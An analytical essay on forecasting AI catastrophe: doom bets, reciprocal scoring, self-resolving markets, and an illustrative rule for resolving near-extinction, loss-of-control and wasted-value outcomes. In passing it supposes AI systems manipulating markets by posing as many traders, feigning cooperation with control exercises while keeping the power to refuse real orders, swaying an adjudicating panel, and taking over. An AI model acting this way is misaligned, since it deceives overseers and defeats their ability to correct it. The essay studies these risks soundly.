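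Default risk also changes the inference. If there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky or his heirs won't pay, Caplan's expected repayment if the world survives falls to $160. At 2% interest, he now gains only if the chance of doom is below 19%. One of Caplan's readers thought the most important question was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness depended on his beliefs, since someone who expects the world to end may save less. A mortgage on the receiver's house would reduce the default risk, but it would hardly be worth arranging for $200.

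People also face different interest rates. Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card at 10% above inflation would owe about $345 after 13 years for each $100 borrowed. That person would save money by repaying $200 instead, even if there were no chance of doom. The economist Scott Sumner asked Caplan how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from getting two well-known people to make their predictions in public.

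The formula assumes that the receiver benefits from the money before the world ends. Suppose Yudkowsky instead saved it at 2% interest until 2030. If the world ended, he would gain nothing, and if it survived, he would have $129 and owe $200. The bet would therefore be a bad one for him however likely doom was. It is attractive only to someone who has a good use for the money soon, so a pessimist who doesn't might reasonably refuse it.

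Greg Colbourn has accepted two such bets. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030. With less than four years to go, the break-even probability of the world ending is about 46% at 2% interest. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* describes the other bet, made with someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports, and will get back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

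That last condition only tests whether one family survives. If Colbourn and his heirs all died in a plane crash, the optimist would lose his money even though no catastrophe had happened. If Colbourn thinks that campaigning makes catastrophe less likely, he may also value a €10,000 donation to PauseAI more than €10,000 to spend on himself. He could then accept the bet even if he thought the probability of catastrophe was well below 46%.

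Prepaid bets are poor at distinguishing small probabilities. At 2% interest over 13 years, someone who gives doom a 1% chance should agree to repay up to $131 for every $100 received now, and someone who gives it a 10% chance should agree to repay up to $144. If the first person's interest rate were 3%, their limit would be $148, higher than the second person's. Most of the forecasts in the 2022 tournament were in this low range. Bets are more informative about people who claim to be nearly certain of doom, since someone who gives it a 90% chance should agree to repay almost $1,300.

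Caplan argues that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years. The argument works better against people who are nearly certain of doom than against those who are moderately afraid. Someone who sees a 20% chance of doom within 13 years and borrows for that period at 3% a year pays, on average, about 1.2% a year, because they may never have to repay. That discount is modest, and they still have an 80% chance of having to repay the whole debt.

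### Predicting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring avoids waiting for the outcome by having forecasters predict one another. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends it for questions that resist ordinary scoring, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. A simple version has four steps:

1. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone studies the question and predicts the other group's median probability.
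3. The organisers compare each prediction with that median.
4. They pay the people who came closest.

The organisers can do all of this within a month, so forecasters' rewards don't depend on anyone surviving until 2100. Ideally, each forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, and so predicts its answer by trying to work out the right one. If everyone thinks this way, the predictions should approach what the evidence supports.

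The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions in its 2022 tournament. The main empirical reason for taking the method seriously is evidence that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers also tend to be more accurate about short-range events. It isn't clear that this relationship holds for events decades away, and nobody can check whether it holds for extinction.

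The superforecasters who did best on reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median for the top fifth was 0.088% for extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This may be because better forecasters were less worried, or because sceptics found it easier to predict a group made up mostly of sceptics, and so scored well whether or not the group was right.

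Critics of reciprocal scoring usually object that it rewards people for predicting opinions instead of events. Under the Brier formula, a forecaster who reports $q$ when the other group's median is $m$ receives a penalty of $(q-m)^2$, so their best report is whatever they expect $m$ to be. Someone with strong private evidence for 30% should still report 1% if they expect the other group to say 1%. If both groups expect each other to say zero, everyone can say zero and receive a perfect score.

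A question about AI training costs shows how reciprocal scoring could go wrong. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024, and the experts gave $65 million. A later, highly uncertain estimate put the cost of GPT-4 at about $60 million. A forecaster who had correctly expected $60 million would have lost points for disagreeing with the superforecasters.

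Groups can also agree because they have read the same material, even when they are kept apart. The tournament's background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%, so 5% was a reasonable guess for a forecaster who wanted to match other people.

Organisers could mix these questions with ones that will soon have answers, and tell forecasters which ones will be scored against events only after they have answered. This would give forecasters a reason to try to be right on every question, as long as they couldn't guess which ones would be scored, but a question about human extinction is easy to recognise.

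### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan et al., 2023) applies a related idea to prediction markets. In a simple version, traders report probabilities one after another, and each can see all the earlier reports. After every report, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When the market closes, the final report is used in place of the outcome. Earlier traders earn more the closer their reports were to the final one, and the last trader gets a fixed fee.

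Suppose three traders report 10%, 6% and 20%, and the market then closes. If the earlier reports are scored against the last one using the Brier formula, the first trader's penalty is 0.01 and the second's is about 0.02. The last report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the last trader could learn from everyone before them. Nobody knows in advance who will be last, so each trader has to consider what a better-informed person would conclude. If the later traders are honest and sensible, earlier traders do best by reporting what they believe.

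That argument assumes ideal traders. Real traders could all settle on zero, as in reciprocal scoring, and each would be right to expect the next to say zero too. The only extra information later traders have may be about earlier traders' mistakes. An AI system could also interfere by posing as many traders, which would give it a good chance of making the final report. The organisers could check identities, but they could not show that the final price was wrong, because they would have no event to compare it with.

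Sempere mentions a slower alternative of asking people now what another group will predict in a year. Forecasters can then earn points by anticipating the evidence that arrives during the year, as well as by guessing what others currently think. The method still fails to reward anyone who expects the catastrophe within the year, because if it happened, the second group would never meet. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the bias is small. If the exercise were repeated every year, each forecast would be scored against the next group's forecast, and none would be scored against whether the catastrophe happened.

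Another approach is to score people only on short-range questions and give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who did best. Sempere calls this a Faustian bargain, because nobody knows how well short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. In one long-running study, experts who forecast slow-moving political changes 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere thinks "isn't terrible". But people can often predict slow-moving things well by assuming that little will change, and a forecaster who relied on that assumption would have an excellent record until AI caused a drastic change.

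## What would a combined test look like, and where would it fail?

A headcount misses AI rule over a population that lives comfortably, a test of control can miss a takeover that nobody challenges, and the result of a test of value depends on who judges. An obvious remedy is to apply all three tests and count a catastrophe if any one of them is met. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly define existential catastrophe as extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, but they propose no numerical thresholds for collapse or disempowerment. An adjudicator would need thresholds, so the rule below supplies them. The rule is an illustration built mainly from published parts, and no forecasting site uses it.

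### The rule

The question is: will unaligned AI cause near-extinction, a century without human control, or a century of waste? The answer is yes if at least one of these outcomes begins before 1 January 2101 and continues for 100 years without a break:

- *Survival.* Fewer than 5,000 humans are alive, on Earth or anywhere else.
- *Control.* At least 5,000 humans are alive, but no person or group of people can reverse AI decisions about whether humans live, how they live or who governs them. The evidence must include three failed attempts to reverse such a decision, or proof that AI systems prevented people from trying.
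- *Value.* At least 99% of the energy that people and AIs use serves ends that more than 80% of the panel consider of little value.

These conditions apply to all three outcomes:

- *Cause.* More than 80% of the panel agree that the outcome would not have happened without AI technology developed after 2022, and that the AI systems pursued ends that the people directing them had not chosen.
- *Successors.* A digital copy of a person counts as a living human if that person freely agreed to the copying. Other successors count if two-thirds of adults approved them in a free vote, and if they keep to a standard that the voters wrote down beforehand.
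- *Adjudicator.* A panel of 20 people from at least ten countries gives the verdict. Each member names a replacement in advance. If no panel can meet, there is no verdict.

The title uses "near-extinction" rather than "extinction" because the criteria allow for 4,000 survivors, and "a century" rather than "permanently" because they cover only that long. Reviewers who use Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* have to check that a headline's claim is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria beneath it. "Will unaligned AI destroy humanity's future?" would fail that check because it claims more than these criteria can show.

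| Number | Reason for choosing it | Is it arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people | Matches the 2022 tournament, so forecasts are comparable | Yes, since fewer people might recover and more might not |
| Start before 2101 | Matches the tournament and the 2023 study | Yes |
| 100 years | Outlasts nearly everyone who was alive at the start | Mostly, and it doesn't prove permanence |
| Three attempts | A single failure could be an accident | Yes, two or five would be as easy to defend |
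| 99% of energy | Gives "nearly all" a definite meaning | Yes |
| 80% of the panel, AI after 2022 | Both come from the 2023 study | Yes |
| Two-thirds of adults | Some countries need a similar majority to change their constitution | Partly |
| 20 members, ten countries | Limits the influence of any one employer or government | Yes |

The cause clause is based on a 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which AI "causes" a catastrophe if more than 80% of a pre-selected panel believe it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. For a question about smaller disasters, they explained that drone attacks in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence was plausible without AI, but a terrorist's bioweapon attack would count if AI had made the weapon much more dangerous. The combined rule excludes such an attack because the AI served the terrorist's ends.

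Their panel was to consist of researchers at Open Philanthropy, half working on global health and well-being and half on the long-term future. Mixing the two groups guards against a single outlook, but all the panellists worked for one foundation, and few of its 2023 staff could still serve in 2100. The combined rule therefore draws panellists from more countries and provides for replacements.

Even so, the rule is a poor fit with published advice on writing questions. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advises leaving little room for discretion, and the site normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. It also recommends a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who saw the future could tell you definitely whether the event in the criteria had happened.

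The survival outcome passes easily. The cause clause may not, since Metaculus gives whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its creators didn't supply as an example of a question that has trouble passing. The value outcome passes, but unhelpfully, because a clairvoyant who might not be able to tell whether the AIs' projects were worthless could still see how 20 people would vote on it. Forecasters would then be predicting the vote. *Systematizing epistemics*, a forum post, contrasts writing the details in advance with stating principles and letting a judge fill in the details later. The survival outcome settles nearly everything in advance, and the value outcome leaves nearly everything to the panel.

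Whoever writes the test should also plan for missing evidence. In a question on economic growth, Rosenberg and colleagues told forecasters that if humanity went extinct, they should assume one worker remained and produced one item with a market value. This assumption makes the growth figure easy to calculate, but after an extinction nobody would be alive to calculate it.

### Eight cases

Suppose each case in the table begins before 2101, the records survive and somebody can judge them. An outcome is "not okay" if it fails Yudkowsky's criterion, which requires at least 20% of the attainable value and no death or other awful fate for existing people.

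| Case | Combined rule | 2023 study | 20% criterion | Where reasonable judges could split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state releases a pathogen that it made with AI, and everyone dies | No, because the AI did as the state asked | Yes, if the state needed recent AI | Not okay | Whether the state needed AI, and whether the AI hid how far the disease would spread |
| AIs peacefully acquire most resources | Yes, if attempts to overrule them fail | No | Depends on how the AIs use the resources | Whether laws that nobody has enforced against AIs still work |
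| People choose to hand over to digital successors | No | No while people live on, unclear after the last one dies | Okay if the successors do well | Whether the choice was free |
| A dictator rules through obedient AI | No, because one human can reverse the AI's decisions | No | Not okay if people suffer badly | Whether the AI really obeys |
| Everyone becomes an upload | No, if each person agreed | No, if everyone chose it | Okay if the uploads live well | Whether people understood what they agreed to, and whether an upload is the same person |
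| Unaligned AIs kill everyone, then flourish | Yes | Yes | Not okay | Whether this is a catastrophe at all |
| Unaligned AI causes a collapse, and civilisation recovers after 300 years | No if 50 million people survive, yes if only 3,000 do | No | Not okay, with one possible exception | Whether a century is long enough to wait |
| People prosper on a millionth of the resources | Disputed | No | Depends on the AIs' projects | Whether people control their own fate, and what the AIs' projects are worth |

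The exception in the collapse row comes from Manifold, where Yudkowsky allows for a civilisation that crashes before anyone builds powerful AGI. This exception could apply if a weaker AI system caused the crash and the next civilisation was wiser.

Extinction followed by flourishing AIs is the only case that all three tests clearly classify as bad, yet some people deny that it is doom. *What's My P(doom) in 2025?* is a play-money market on its creator's probability of doom. The creator, a user called Joern, first defined doom as human extinction, but in January 2024 changed the definition so that a superintelligence could kill everyone without causing doom if it filled the universe with "excitement, wonder and happiness". One commenter asked how that was not doom, and compared it to colonisers wiping out an indigenous people and then living better on their land than the victims had. Joern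 replied that they might be using different definitions. The three tests agree here only because each treats the deaths of existing people as decisive.

Another commenter in the same discussion described a version of the dictator case, in which a ruler uses an AI that is superhuman only at engineering, gains a century's lead in technology, conquers the world and sets up a permanent police state. The commenter called this "gloomy, but a non-doom scenario". Greenblatt, in his comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, counts totalitarian lock-in as an existential risk from AI, though not as AI takeover.

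The combined rule excludes both this police state and the pathogen, which is right only if the test is meant for unaligned AI rather than for every catastrophe that AI makes possible. Deleting the words about the AI's ends from the cause clause would give the wider test. It would also make the rule easier to apply, since the panel would no longer need to know what the AI was trying to do.

Real events may resemble several rows at once. Some sceptics in the 2023 study thought that humans and AI might gradually merge in a way that didn't fit the forecasting questions. Suppose a person replaces a tenth of their brain with machinery each decade. Under the combined rule, they would still seem to be a living human after the first operation, but it is unclear whether they would be after the tenth. The consent clause couldn't apply, because nobody would have made a copy.

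Questions about AI catastrophe are ambiguous in some of the outcomes that informed people expect. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* says that most questions become ambiguous only in unlikely circumstances, though one of its examples needed an arbiter to decide what it means for a restaurant to "regularly sell" something.

### Temporary disasters and permanent collapses

The 100-year minimum can produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose an unaligned AI destroys the world's industry and then stops working, leaving 3,000 people alive. The population stays below 5,000 for 300 years before rebuilding civilisation. The question would resolve yes after a century, even though humanity later recovers. *Best practices for question writing* lists such "spurious resolutions", in which events fit a question's wording but not its purpose, among the common failures of forecasting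 questions.

Suppose that 50 million people survive. There are plenty of humans, no working AI makes decisions for them, and they spend their energy on staying alive. None of the three outcomes holds, so the test's answer is no. That is correct if they recover after 300 years, but wrong if they remain foragers for ever. The 2023 study's threshold for world output would detect that permanent collapse, at least in principle.

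Adding an outcome for low output would close the gap, but the rule would still need a way to tell a long collapse from a permanent one. Raising the minimum duration to 1,000 years would exclude most temporary disasters that have, for example, a 0.5% chance of ending each year. Such a disaster has about a 61% chance of lasting 100 years, but only a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000. However, if the disaster began in 2100, the panel couldn't announce a yes until 3100, and it would need to replace its members dozens of times.

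The alternative is to keep the 100-year period and also require an explanation of why recovery is impossible, as Sienicki and Sienicki do for any claim of permanence. The panel could then reject a yes for the 3,000 survivors if they still had fertile land, tools and children. This test would give a verdict sooner than waiting 1,000 years, but it would be harder to check. Any survivor can count 100 years, but only experts could assess whether a small population might rebuild, and they might disagree.

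### A loss of control that nobody tests

The rule can also miss a takeover that leaves people comfortable. If they never seriously try to overrule the AIs, there will be no failed attempts to record. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a lasting takeover that people survive, but thinks the required evidence would appear in only 40% of such takeovers. Their forecast for the control outcome should then be 4%. Anyone who read that as the chance of losing control would underestimate the risk the forecaster sees by more than half.

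One fix is to let the panel infer the loss of control from what the AIs can do. In the same comments on the 2023 study, Greenblatt suggested asking when the capability gap between AIs and present-day humans will be as wide as the one between humans and field mice. His comparison covers what all AIs could do if they worked together, ignoring any deliberate checks on their power. A panel could judge whether the gap was that wide without waiting for a confrontation. But the gap could be that wide while the checks were working perfectly, so the panel would still have to judge whether the checks would hold, and two careful members could disagree about that for decades.

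Governments could instead keep the evidence public by reversing one important AI decision every ten years. But that would be disruptive, and an AI could cooperate with a scheduled exercise while keeping the power to refuse a real order. It would be easy to check that five exercises had succeeded, but a "no" based on them might still be wrong.

### The millionth of the resources

The combined rule does worst when people prosper on a millionth of the resources, because two of its outcomes are in dispute. Some judges would say people control their fate because they run their own affairs. Others would reply that the AIs decided how much of the universe people could have, and that nobody can reverse that decision. If the panel finds no loss of control, the verdict depends on whether the AIs' projects have much value.

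The 80% requirement makes a yes unlikely whenever that question is controversial. Suppose each of the 20 members has a 75% chance of finding the projects nearly worthless, and they decide independently. The chance of getting the 17 votes needed for a yes is then about 23%. If each member's chance is 90%, the chance of a yes rises to 87%. Four dissenters are enough to block a yes, so an AI that wanted a favourable verdict would need to win over only four people. A yes would be harder to block under a simple majority, but 11 members could then overrule nine on a question of values.

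The rule would be much easier to check if it dropped the vote and the answer was yes whenever people controlled less than 1% of the energy in use. Investigators with good records could settle that without discussing ethics. But the answer would then be yes even if the AIs' share supported vast numbers of joyful minds and the people affected were delighted with the arrangement, which many people wouldn't regard as a civilisation-ending catastrophe.

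With a 99% threshold, the panel would also answer no for a future that wastes 98% of its energy. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether people should care only about "drastic" losses of potential, since smaller improvements to civilisation's course might be worth more in expectation than reducing existential risk. The panel could instead publish an estimate of how much value humanity had lost, but it would then have to distinguish a 40% loss from a 60% loss, which is harder than recognising a near-total loss.

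### Three figures or one

Forecasters could report a probability for each outcome or one probability that any of them will happen. The 2023 study collected both kinds of answer about its own list of bad outcomes. These were some of the medians for the period before 2100:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned figure divided by sceptic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
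| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
| People use AI in ways that make well-being very low | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Any outcome on the full list | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |

The separate rows show a very large disagreement about extinction and a small one, in the opposite direction, about misuse that makes people miserable. The last row alone would suggest that the concerned group was almost five times as worried about AI in general. A total would also make Greenblatt's views easy to misread, because he broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than those outcomes.

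A total can also fall when part of it rises. In an update to the market on doom, Joern reported growing more confident that humanity would lose control to an unaligned superintelligence. Joern's probability of doom still fell, because Joern also thought it more likely than before that the AI would spare people and sell them to benevolent aliens, which the market's definition counts as "Not Doom". A reader who followed only the total would have seen good news about AI and missed that Joern thought loss of control had become more likely.

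Separate figures also fit the published advice better. Metaculus suggests breaking a vague question, such as whether the United States will decline as a world power, into several definite ones about the country's GDP rank, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a portfolio of questions because rigorous answers to the most relevant ones may take decades. With separate figures, the survival forecast remains usable even if people cannot agree how to judge value.

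Adding the chances of the separate outcomes doesn't give the total, because the outcomes can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki write that multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome doesn't generally work either, since the outcomes may share causes. Suppose a forecaster gives 4% to the survival outcome, 9% to control and 8% to value. The survival and control outcomes can't both happen under the combined rule. Each would have to begin between now and 2100 and last a century, so the periods would overlap, and the population can't be above and below 5,000 at the same time. Together they contribute 13%. But AIs could also waste nearly all resources after killing or overruling people, so the total could be anything from 13% to 21%.

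Asking about the parts can also distort the answers. According to a note on Yudkowsky's Manifold market, people tend to give an outcome more probability when it is divided into many subcategories and the alternative is left whole. His market lists more than a dozen ways for AI to turn out okay, and traders gave 3% to one that was written as a joke. A list of catastrophes could inflate estimates of the total risk in the same way. Organisers could check for this by asking one random group for the total alone and another for the parts as well.

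The total has an advantage when a case lies on the border between outcomes. If AIs that rule the world keep 4,900 people alive, the survival outcome holds, but if they keep 5,100 alive, the control outcome may hold instead. Forecasters who disagree about which number is more likely would give different figures for each outcome but could give the same total.

It therefore makes sense to ask forecasters for the total as well as the three separate probabilities. If the forecaster who gave 4%, 9% and 8% puts the total at 14%, readers can work out that only one percentage point comes from futures in which the value outcome alone holds. Removing the panel's vote on value would then make the rule much easier to check and lower this forecaster's total only to 13%. If another forecaster with the same three figures gave a total of 21%, removing the vote would lower it by 8 points, to 13%.
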